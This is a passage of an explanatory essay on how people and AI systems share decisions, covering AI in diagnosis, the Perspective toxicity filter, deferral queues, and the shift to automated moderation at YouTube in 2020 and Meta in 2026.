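In the best-known study of deskilling in medicine, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had begun using AI during colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They counted only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

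The study was observational, though, so the fall may have come from changes in the patients or the doctors' workload over the same months. Even if AI caused it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to a program that highlights growths and searched less carefully when it was off, in which case they might recover after a few weeks without it. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over years. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to months with or without AI, then tested all of them unaided, would give a clearer answer.

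### When a person and a model beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

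The result depended on which was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI happened to be equally accurate on two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
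|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. If so, giving doctors AI advice works best where they are already skilled and the hospital needs the AI least. A department that introduces AI because it outperforms the doctors can expect doctors using its advice to do somewhat worse than the AI alone.

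Combinations of people and AI lost performance on average when participants chose between fixed options, as in most diagnosis. They tended to gain when participants created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many of them tested students or online workers instead of professionals.

### Giving each case to the model or the doctor

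These results suggest that the model and the doctor should work on different cases. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate whether each X-ray should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing a finding. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should *not* see the AI's prediction. An ideal reader should see the prediction far more often, so the recommendation to separate them depends on the mistakes that real readers make.

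The calculation covers one finding at a time, and nobody has tested the resulting system. Radiologists might also read a case differently if they knew the AI had passed it to them because its prediction was uncertain. Few experiments have directly tested giving people and AI separate roles. Only three of those pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned different parts of a task to each in advance. These combinations slightly outperformed whichever of the two was better alone, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that they did worse.

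Doctors and models can also judge the same case separately, with software merging their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, such groups were more accurate than doctors or models alone because doctors and models make different mistakes. This approach avoids the problem of doctors misjudging the AI's advice, but no fixed way of merging answers is safe in every situation. It also doesn't ease the shortage of doctors, since at least one must still review every case.

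### Better advice and better-trained doctors

The other conclusion is that researchers have presented AI advice badly, to people who weren't trained to use it. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that an AI should show how probable each output is and that users should learn how it reasons. Both ideas are sensible, but neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

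The form of an explanation may matter more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. Neither a diagnosis without reasoning nor a ranked list of five diagnoses made a clear difference. The list also misled radiologists the most. When its top diagnosis was wrong, they gave that diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning.

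However, the radiologists rejected errors about equally well when they saw a diagnosis with no reasoning, so the reasoning may not have helped them spot mistakes. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases, against 75%). Among cases where every form of advice was equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant benefit.

A system can also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online workers who predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. After participants made a prediction, a second model decided whether to show them the algorithm's estimate. They accepted 74% of this selective advice, compared with 31% when advice was always shown, and their predictions were more accurate. But they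 also wrongly rated 51% of the defendants who did break the terms as low-risk, up from 42% with constant advice. A similar shift would be dangerous in cancer screening, though doctors may respond differently from online workers.

Feedback may be the most useful addition. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had given participants feedback by telling them the right answer after each case. Combinations of person and AI tended to beat the better of the two when people received both explanations and feedback, but clearly did worse when people received explanations without feedback. None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this result.

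A Pakistani trial that Bentegeac and colleagues cite fits this view. After a course on using AI, doctors with a language model scored 71.4%, while those without one scored 42.6%. But the trial can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the model.

In breast screening, feedback on a missed cancer can take years, so radiologists can't learn from their daily work when to overrule an AI. They could practise on old mammograms with known outcomes, including cancers the AI missed. This resembles the simulator training Bainbridge recommended.

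Separating the roles of doctor and AI has somewhat better support for narrow image-reading tasks where the AI is more accurate and can flag uncertain cases. It is less suited to diagnosis from a conversation, where the doctor has to gather the information anyway. In the kidney trial, which tested this kind of diagnosis, doctors' main failure was rejecting correct suggestions, which training might reduce.

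### Stronger models

GPT-5 is the newest model named in these trials, and current models are stronger. The X-ray program that Agarwal and colleagues tested dates from 2019, and they leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI. The scores for models working alone are therefore out of date, but people probably still misjudge advice in the same ways.

A better model makes it harder for a doctor to add anything. If the model is wrong on a share e of cases, and the doctor corrects a share c of its errors but spoils a share s of its correct answers, the doctor reduces the total number of errors only when

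e × c > (1 − e) × s.

A hypothetical doctor corrects 30% of a model's errors and changes 4% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the model makes 250 errors in 1,000 cases, the doctor corrects 75 and adds 30, leaving 205. If it makes 50, the doctor corrects 15 and adds 38, leaving 73. The same behaviour reduces errors with the weaker model and increases them with the stronger one.

Doctors might overrule a stronger model less often. That would lower s, but probably also c, because it is harder to stay alert for rarer errors. Doctors could still do better than the model by using information it lacks, such as the patient histories in the X-ray experiment.

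## Filters for toxic comments

The doctors in those trials weighed a model's advice on each case, but a large news site gets too many comments for moderators to do the same. Publishers instead let a filter decide on some comments and leave the rest to people. The best-known filter is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026.

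### From raters' labels to a score

Jigsaw trained its Perspective model on comments that human raters had labelled as toxic or not. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The model learned which wording tends to go with the raters' labels. It gives each new comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with separate scores for insults, threats and other kinds of abuse.

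The publisher decides what to do with the score. It might publish everything below 0.3, remove everything above 0.9 and send the rest to a moderator. The Southeast Missourian, a US newspaper, sorted comments into three categories and handled those below a certain score automatically. At the same time, it scheduled more people and more hours for reviewing comments.

The score looks like a probability, but it isn't one. Jigsaw normalised it on a collection of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, and toxic comments are much rarer on most sites. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that collection, the chance on a real site would depend on the site's base rate:

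odds that the comment is toxic = [score ÷ (1 − score)] × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)].

If a filter is calibrated on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, a score of 0.9 would mean a 16% chance that a comment is toxic on a site where 2% of comments are toxic, and a 69% chance on a site where 20% are. At the 2% site, a comment would need a score above 0.98 to be more likely toxic than harmless. Each publisher therefore has to set its thresholds using a sample of its own comments.

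Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse after that point doesn't affect the score. This limit is missing from Perspective's published documentation.

### More open articles at The New York Times

*The New York Times* developed its 2017 comment system, Moderator, with Jigsaw. According to CNN (2017), the newspaper used the system to raise the share of articles open to comments from about 10% to about 25% without adding staff, and hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year. Poynter (2017) reports that the newspaper would probably have kept the remaining 20% closed anyway, because they included breaking news and obituaries of notorious people.

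Moderator was approving about 20% of comments by itself in 2017, according to Digital Trends' *Alphabet is helping The New York Times improve its comments section*. That is too little to explain the increase in articles open to comments. If comments had grown in step with open articles, from 12,000 to 30,000 a day, the same 14 moderators would have had 24,000 left to handle, twice as many as before. Most of the gain would have to come from moderators working faster with comments sorted by score. The newly opened articles may also have attracted fewer comments than those the newspaper had already chosen to open.

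Some smaller operations saved time too. Jigsaw says in a press release that the Portuguese publisher Cofina needed 60% less human moderation for its sports and financial papers, which saved at least two hours a day. By those figures, moderation may have taken little more than three hours a day before.

### What replaces Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI can do more. Jigsaw stopped taking new users after February 2026 and offers no help moving to another service.

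Publishers were already exposed to changes they didn't control, because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting them stay on an old version. When researchers rescored a widely used collection of texts with a later version, about 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A publisher that left its threshold alone during such an update might have removed far fewer comments without deciding to.

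Hartmann and colleagues find similar problems in the alternatives. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the model's name. Detoxify, an open-source filter, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its developers warn that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone. Newer models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy along with the comment, so a publisher can state its own rules, but the result depends on how well the policy is written.

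### Errors on identity and dialect

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that the company's Perspective model scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Jigsaw then ran a public competition to fix the problem.

Unbalanced training data can cause a filter to flag harmless comments. Suppose 1,000 training comments contain the word "gay" and 600 of them are toxic, compared with 10% of all training comments. A model that relies heavily on single words will treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity, even in harmless comments.

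In 2019, Sap and colleagues documented a related error in academic classifiers, which flagged African American English disproportionately often. Perspective did the same. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that it relied on surface features such as dialect markers, but Jigsaw didn't document the labelling well enough for outsiders to tell whether the fault lay with the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments. Perspective also missed abuse. In one test, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

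If a site bans users after repeated removals, a modest difference in false alarm rates can lead to a large difference in bans. Suppose a site bans anyone who has three of their last 20 comments removed, and its filter wrongly removes 5% of harmless comments in standard English but 10% of those in a dialect. If the errors are independent, someone who writes 20 harmless comments in standard English has an 8% chance of being banned, compared with 32% for someone who writes them in the dialect.

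These findings concern older classifiers and don't show how current language models behave. A language model can consider the conversation around a comment, while Perspective ignored it. But language models may have inherited some of the old errors, because Google and others used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. This would have removed a disproportionate amount of harmless text in African American English and by gay and transgender writers, leaving the models with fewer examples to learn from. Developers then often used Perspective to measure the toxicity of the finished models' output, which could not reveal the problem.

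Netidee's tests on German comments measured agreement with professional moderators, but this can't show whether a language model has these faults, because the model may share the moderators' biases. A better test would give the model pairs of harmless comments that differ only in dialect or in the group they name, and compare the false alarm rates.

### When raters disagree

"Toxic" has no agreed standard, whereas researchers can check a retinopathy program against an established grading scale. Even Jigsaw used two definitions. Its public one requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while its instructions to raters accepted either. It is also doubtful that rude comments drive people away, since hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there in one experiment.

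Raters' backgrounds and beliefs influence how they label borderline comments, which limits how accurate any filter can be. Suppose everyone agrees on 900 of 1,000 comments, but only 60% of people would call each of the other 100 toxic. A filter that always gives the majority's label will match a randomly chosen reader's labels on 960 comments on average, and no filter can do better.

The labels in a test also depend partly on which raters happen to be chosen. If three randomly chosen raters vote on each of the 100 disputed comments, the vote will go against the majority of the public 35% of the time. A filter that always matched the majority of the public would therefore score only about 96.5% on the whole test. A different three raters per comment would reverse about 46 of the 100 disputed labels, so a one-point lead for one filter over another may be due to the choice of raters, especially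 since almost any filter would get the 900 easy comments right.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend scores that reflect how far people agree about a comment, so that disputed comments can be identified. A publisher could send these comments to a moderator. But the moderator's decision is also an opinion, and there is no equivalent of a medical biopsy to show later who was right. Deferring to the moderator is still useful because the moderator knows the site's rules and can explain the decision to the commenter.

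### Choosing in advance where the filter may act

Most triage rules use the model's confidence to choose which comments go to people. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested a rule that people write themselves. A moderator searches for a word, sees which comments containing it the model labels toxic, and decides whether to trust the model on comments with that word. The filter then acts on a comment only if it contains an approved word and the model labels it toxic. The site handles all other comments another way, such as by hand.

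Reddit moderators already use keyword rules, which apply to every comment that contains a given word. Suppose 200 comments contain a certain swear word and 120 of them are toxic. A keyword rule would be right 60% of the time. If the model flags 110 of the 200 and 100 of those are toxic, its flags would be right 91% of the time, but it would miss 20 toxic comments that the keyword rule catches.

In the experiment, 240 online workers each had to write at least ten rules. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which didn't. In each half, a quarter wrote plain keyword rules and the rest wrote delegation rules.

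On both sites, a larger share of the flagged comments was toxic under the delegation rules than with the model alone. On Wikipedia, delegation also did better than the plain keyword rules. One of the most productive words there was "you". It would be unworkable as a plain keyword rule, but it worked with delegation because the model could distinguish personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

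On Reddit, delegation was no better than plain rules, because the model was much less accurate there. Relying on the model's confidence would not have solved this, since 42% of the comments it flagged were harmless even at a confidence threshold of 0.93. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of the model in a real Reddit community, the moderators asked them to turn it off because of false alarms.

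Some workers also saw a list of the 15 words the model relied on most. When the researchers applied each worker's rules together, these workers' rules did worse on Reddit than plain keyword rules. The list may have led them to pick a common swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly. This resembles the automation bias of a doctor who follows bad advice, but a bad rule affects every comment it covers rather than one case.

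Keyword rules also miss abuse that contains no telltale word, and a rule built on a slur can flag comments by the people it is meant to protect. The model wrongly flagged a Reddit comment in which a Pakistani player complained about a ban for using a slur against Pakistanis. Professional moderators might choose better rules than online workers did, but they would need to recheck those rules as language changed.

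### When reviewers can't keep up

Deferral works only if someone is free to read the deferred posts. The basic methods for learning to defer limit how many cases go to reviewers, but assume that reviewers answer at once. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds a queue of posts waiting for review. It cites Facebook's figures for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

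In a hypothetical example, a site defers 100 posts an hour to its reviewers, who can read 50 an hour, in order of arrival. Each post stays up while it waits, and people stop looking at it after 24 hours.

| Hours since the start | Posts waiting | Wait for a new post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 hour |
| 6 | 300 | 6 hours |
| 12 | 600 | 12 hours |
| 24 | 1,200 | 24 hours |

After a day, the reviewers are as busy as ever but reach each new post only when nobody is looking at it any more. From then on, sending every post to review does as little good as sending none. If the site sent only 50 posts an hour to review and left the other 50 to the model, half the posts would get a prompt review. Reviewing the newest posts first would have much the same effect, because the oldest would stay in the queue until nobody was looking at them.

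Lykouris and Weng's rule for which posts to defer weighs the benefit of a review against the length of the queue. The model first makes its best guess about whether to keep or remove a post. Let r be the expected harm per hour from that guess being wrong, and ℓ the number of hours the post matters. Without a review, the expected harm is r × ℓ. With a review after d hours, it is r × d, so a long wait uses up the benefit. The rule defers a post if

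β × r × ℓ ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting,

where β determines how long the queue may get.

Suppose text posts from one source are harmful half the time, while videos are harmful 95% of the time. If a wrongful removal does as much harm as leaving up a harmful post, r is 0.5 for the texts. The model should remove the videos, so r is 0.05 for them. If texts and videos matter for equally long, the rule allows about ten times as many texts as videos in the queue.

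A fixed threshold can't adjust when posts surge or fewer reviewers are available. Lykouris and Weng proved that its excess harm over an idealised benchmark can grow in proportion to how long posts matter. Under their rule, the excess harm grows at most with the square root of that time, so the upper limit doubles if posts matter four times as long.

The queue also affects what the model learns, because reviewers' decisions become its training labels. In one simulation, the system started with no information about videos and left them up by default. Text posts always had the longer queue, so reviewers saw only text posts. Without any labels for videos, the system left up all of the roughly 38,000 that arrived, about 36,000 of which were harmful. Reserving one place at the front of the queue for types of post the model had not yet learned to classify fixed the problem, and the model learned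 early on that most videos were harmful.

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right, which is hard to defend for toxic comments. They also assume that a post does the same harm in every hour that it matters. If most people see a post within two hours, the queue in the example becomes nearly useless after two hours instead of 24.

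## Replacing human moderators: YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2026

A platform that loses reviewers has to leave more posts up unchecked or let software remove more of them unchecked. YouTube suddenly faced this choice in March 2020, when the pandemic emptied its offices. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, deliberately reduced human review in 2026 and gave much of the work to language models. These two changes are the closest thing to a test of what happens when human review shrinks on a very large platform, though neither was a controlled experiment.

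### YouTube sends its reviewers home

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged suspicious videos and people decided whether to remove them. The company had set the software to flag anything that might break the rules, according to Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*. That setting makes sense when people check the flags. Reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

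Many of the reviewers could not do this work from home. Some were contractors without the means to work remotely, according to *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020), a post by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Privacy concerns also ruled out doing all moderation from home, according to the Cato Institute, a US think tank. On 16 March, YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos without human review.

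YouTube let its software remove the videos it flagged without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. Removing only what its remaining reviewers had time to check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. YouTube accepted more mistakes than usual on violent extremism and child safety. To limit the damage, it did not issue a strike (a formal penalty against the uploader's channel) for an unreviewed removal unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also put extra resources into appeals.

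TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* give the main figures from YouTube's enforcement reports. The percentages in the table are calculated from these figures.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
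| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals doubled mainly because the number of removals nearly doubled. Uploaders appealed about the same share of removals as before, but they won twice as often. If appeals uncover a constant share of the mistakes, a removal in the second quarter was about twice as likely to be wrong as before. The real increase may have been larger, because uploaders who received no strike had less reason to appeal.

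The total number of mistaken removals is unknown. YouTube reversed 161,000 removals, so that is roughly the minimum. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be 5.6 million. That is surely too high, since people mostly appeal when they think the removal was wrong.

The increase in removals also looks larger when compared with the first quarter of 2020 than with April–June 2019, when YouTube removed almost nine million videos, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Removals in April–June 2020 were 87% higher than in the previous quarter but only 27% higher than a year earlier. Google also changed how it counts appeals in June 2020, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, and people used social media differently during lockdown.

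More importantly, none of these figures measures the benefit. YouTube accepted wrongful removals to leave fewer harmful videos up, but nobody outside the company can tell how many harmful videos the software caught that a smaller human team would have missed. The comparison is good evidence only that a threshold suited to software with human checks produces many more mistakes without those checks.

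By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter (2020). YouTube also needed reviewers' decisions to train the software and check its accuracy.

Software was the first to detect 95% of the videos YouTube removed in spring 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and 93% of those removed two years later, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* (2022). Platforms often quote such figures, but these figures don't measure how many videos software removed without a person's approval.

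### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

YouTube lost its reviewers before its software was ready to replace them. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, but only where they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They worked in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Meta said it would rely less on outside contractors, but that people would still play a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

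Human review had begun to shrink before this. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta, and a union has since asked a court to cancel the redundancies. AI may not have taken over all of the lost work. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the platforms were also moving some of it elsewhere.

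Meta said AI was doing half of its content review by June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). It planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation. The *Financial Times* expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited quality instead.

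In July, *The New York Times* reported on people who had lost their accounts by mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the case of Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband to nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception and rejected her appeal a week later. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. Meta said that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence against the new systems, but they do show that an appeal can fail to reverse a mistaken ban.

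The *Guardian* published interviews with Meta employees in November. In a passage quoted in Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026), one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the same employee had several times tried to raise an issue with a moderation team and found that the whole team was gone. The employees also said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed harmless posts.

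These employees are anonymous and have watched colleagues lose their jobs, so they may be biased against the replacement, but they are also among the few people who can see how it works. Their account is consistent with a count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 Meta account takedowns in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the 2025 rate, but the count could have risen simply because more people have heard of the group.

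### What it would take to check the 13% figure

Meta responded to the *Guardian* that its newer systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

Some of Meta's other figures suggest that its new AI systems did not cause a wave of wrongful removals across the whole platform. The company regularly estimates its precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, after AI had taken over half of the reviewing, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). However, these figures cover removed content, and a person can wrongly lose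 an account without changing the average.

The claimed improvement is modest. If reviewers remove 910 posts correctly and 90 wrongly, a system with 13% fewer wrongful removals and 10% more correct ones would remove 1,001 correctly and 78 wrongly. Wrongful removals would fall from 9% to about 7% of all removals. This assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals, which Meta's statement leaves unclear. For comparison, Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it halved its mistakes in the United States after changing its approach to enforcement in January 2025, long before the new systems arrived.

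An outsider can't judge the claim without knowing which posts were in the test and how many there were. Language models may be much better than people at spotting fake celebrity accounts, which was one of Meta's early successes, and worse at judging political satire. With error rates of around 9%, a test would need about 9,000 separate decisions each from the models and the human moderators to detect a 13% difference reliably, and as many again for every language or type of content that Meta wanted to check separately.

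An average can also hide a decline in some languages. Suppose nine-tenths of reviewers' mistakes are in widely used languages and one-tenth in all the others. If AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, the total still falls by 13%. This is a realistic worry because earlier systems did badly in some languages. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital civil liberties group, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Older comment filters had a similar problem with dialects.

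Someone also has to decide which removals were mistakes. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company has people label a sample of removals for its regular precision estimates, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements. A fair test of AI against reviewers would need labellers who don't know whether AI or a reviewer made each decision, and a standard independent of the models' training. The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, so labels produced in the same way could share the models' errors, which would then be counted as correct.

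The comparison also depends on which humans and which model took part. Reviewers on a team that has just lost half its members probably make more mistakes than before, which would improve the AI's relative score. A result for one model also does not carry over to another. The Decoder reports that Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, but Meta gave the same two percentages in June, July and November.

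The most important missing detail is whether the test gave more weight to severe mistakes. In a hypothetical test, AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers but more of the worst kind:

| | Reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed | 990 | 840 |
| Innocent users banned for child exploitation | 10 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 1,000 | 870 |

The AI makes 150 fewer minor mistakes but 20 more severe ones, so it does more harm overall if a false ban is more than 7.5 times as harmful as a wrongly removed post. Most people would put the ratio far higher. Nothing suggests that Meta's real figures look like this, but its two averages don't rule it out.

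A test on a sample of posts would also miss sudden failures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

### Volume, speed and harm to moderators

The volume of posts rules out a return to full human review. A former member of Meta's adult nudity team writes that users reported over a million items a day to that team alone (*Who watches the automated watchmen*, on the blog of Checkstep, a company that sells moderation tools). Reviewing a million items a day at 30 seconds each would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

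Software is also fast enough to prevent harm that a human reviewer could only respond to afterwards. In spring 2022, more than 72% of the rule-breaking videos that YouTube's software detected first had fewer than ten views when YouTube removed them. Language models may extend this advantage to posts that older classifiers get wrong, since the newer models are supposed to handle satire and changing slang better.

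Moderation also affects the people who do it, who watch killings, abuse and torture for hours a day. Most large platforms outsource this work to poorer countries, where some workers reportedly earn as little as $6 a day and others describe traumatic conditions, according to an older EFF article. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group, argued in 2020 that automation was no substitute for mental health support and fair pay. Moderators do need both, but automation also reduces the number of people who have to see disturbing images, which support and pay do not.

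This argument could justify using a model even if it makes slightly more mistakes than people do. The journalist Charles Arthur, whom Heer quotes, complains that critics disapprove of traumatising moderators and then object when AI takes over the work. His complaint has some merit, but the argument only covers disturbing material, not, for example, an appeal by an English teacher accused of fraud. Automation also doesn't remove the harm entirely because, as EFF points out, people still have to label disturbing examples to train the models.

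### Appeals that software decides

A wrongful ban does less damage if the user can get it reversed quickly. In its March announcement, Meta gave people a key role in such appeals, but Constantin describes Hanson's rejection as automated and reports that Meta had said it would let AI handle appeals. A "key role" could mean reading every appeal or writing the rules for a model that reads them.

An appeal is useful to the extent that the second decision is independent of the first. If a model decides the appeal, it may repeat the original mistake. Suppose software wrongly bans 1,000 accounts and every owner appeals. A person who recognises 80% of the mistakes would restore 800 accounts. A second model might be just as accurate on ordinary cases but detect only 20% of these mistakes, because it learned from the same examples as the first, so it would restore 200.

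The facts that would clear a user are often outside the account. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. A system that looked only at what the accounts had posted could have classified the material correctly and still wrongly blamed her for it. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after *The New York Times* intervened.

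Automated checks loose enough to let people like Rodney recover their accounts may also let in people like her hackers. In May 2026, according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A trained employee who can ask questions has a better chance of telling owners from hackers, but Meta has fewer such employees than before. One told the *Guardian* that even users who know someone at the company now struggle to reach anybody who can help.

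In its rejection, Meta also told Hanson, "You cannot request another review of this decision", and said it would permanently delete her information. After that, nobody can correct a mistake. Successful appeals don't always last, either. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later for a different reason, and then restored it again.

Users in the EU have further protection: EU law requires some human involvement in handling complaints, and users can take disputes to Appeals Centre Europe. But the centre says that platforms withhold the evidence it needs to review suspended accounts (Page, 2026, *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*).

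Automating appeals also makes it harder to improve the models. When a person reverses a ban, the company learns that its software was wrong and can train it on the corrected case. If software rejects the appeal, the ban looks correct. The model's error rate could appear to fall because nobody is finding the errors. Similarly, the system in Lykouris and Weng's simulation did not learn that most videos were harmful until reviewers looked at some.

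### EFF's change of view

*Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* (York and McSherry, April 2020) set out the Electronic Frontier Foundation's position on the switch to automated moderation. York and McSherry argued that the technology doesn't work at scale, can't judge nuance as people can and barely works in some languages. They praised YouTube for withholding strikes and Twitter for issuing only temporary suspensions. But they warned that emergency measures tend to outlast the emergency, and asked platforms to promise to restore and expand human review after the crisis.

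Six years later, in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accept that the emergency measure became permanent, and now ask under what conditions companies should use AI. They still think it removes too much and treats some groups worse than others. But they see relief for moderators as its main benefit, and acknowledge that models might become more precise than the systems they criticised.

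Their eight recommendations keep the 2020 demands for transparency and appeals. They ask companies to disclose when software makes decisions and to have people decide appeals promptly. They also ask companies to audit the software regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and to use it to help moderators rather than replace them. They ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate how platforms design their systems.

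If the demand that software should only help moderators means that a person must approve every removal, the volume of posts makes it hard to meet. Having people review appeals is more practical because most users never appeal. If each of YouTube's 325,000 appeals in spring 2020 had taken a reviewer five minutes, fewer than 60 full-time staff could have handled the whole quarter's appeals.

Meta's task would be much larger. Its own figures, which Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, show that it wrongly removed about 53 million items in the third quarter of 2025. If users had appealed all of these removals and each appeal had taken five minutes to review, Meta would have needed about 9,000 reviewers, before counting appeals against correct removals. Meta could reduce that number by having people decide only the appeals where a mistake would do the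 most harm, such as those against permanent bans, and by keeping the account's data until someone has read the appeal.

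## Models that search code for bugs

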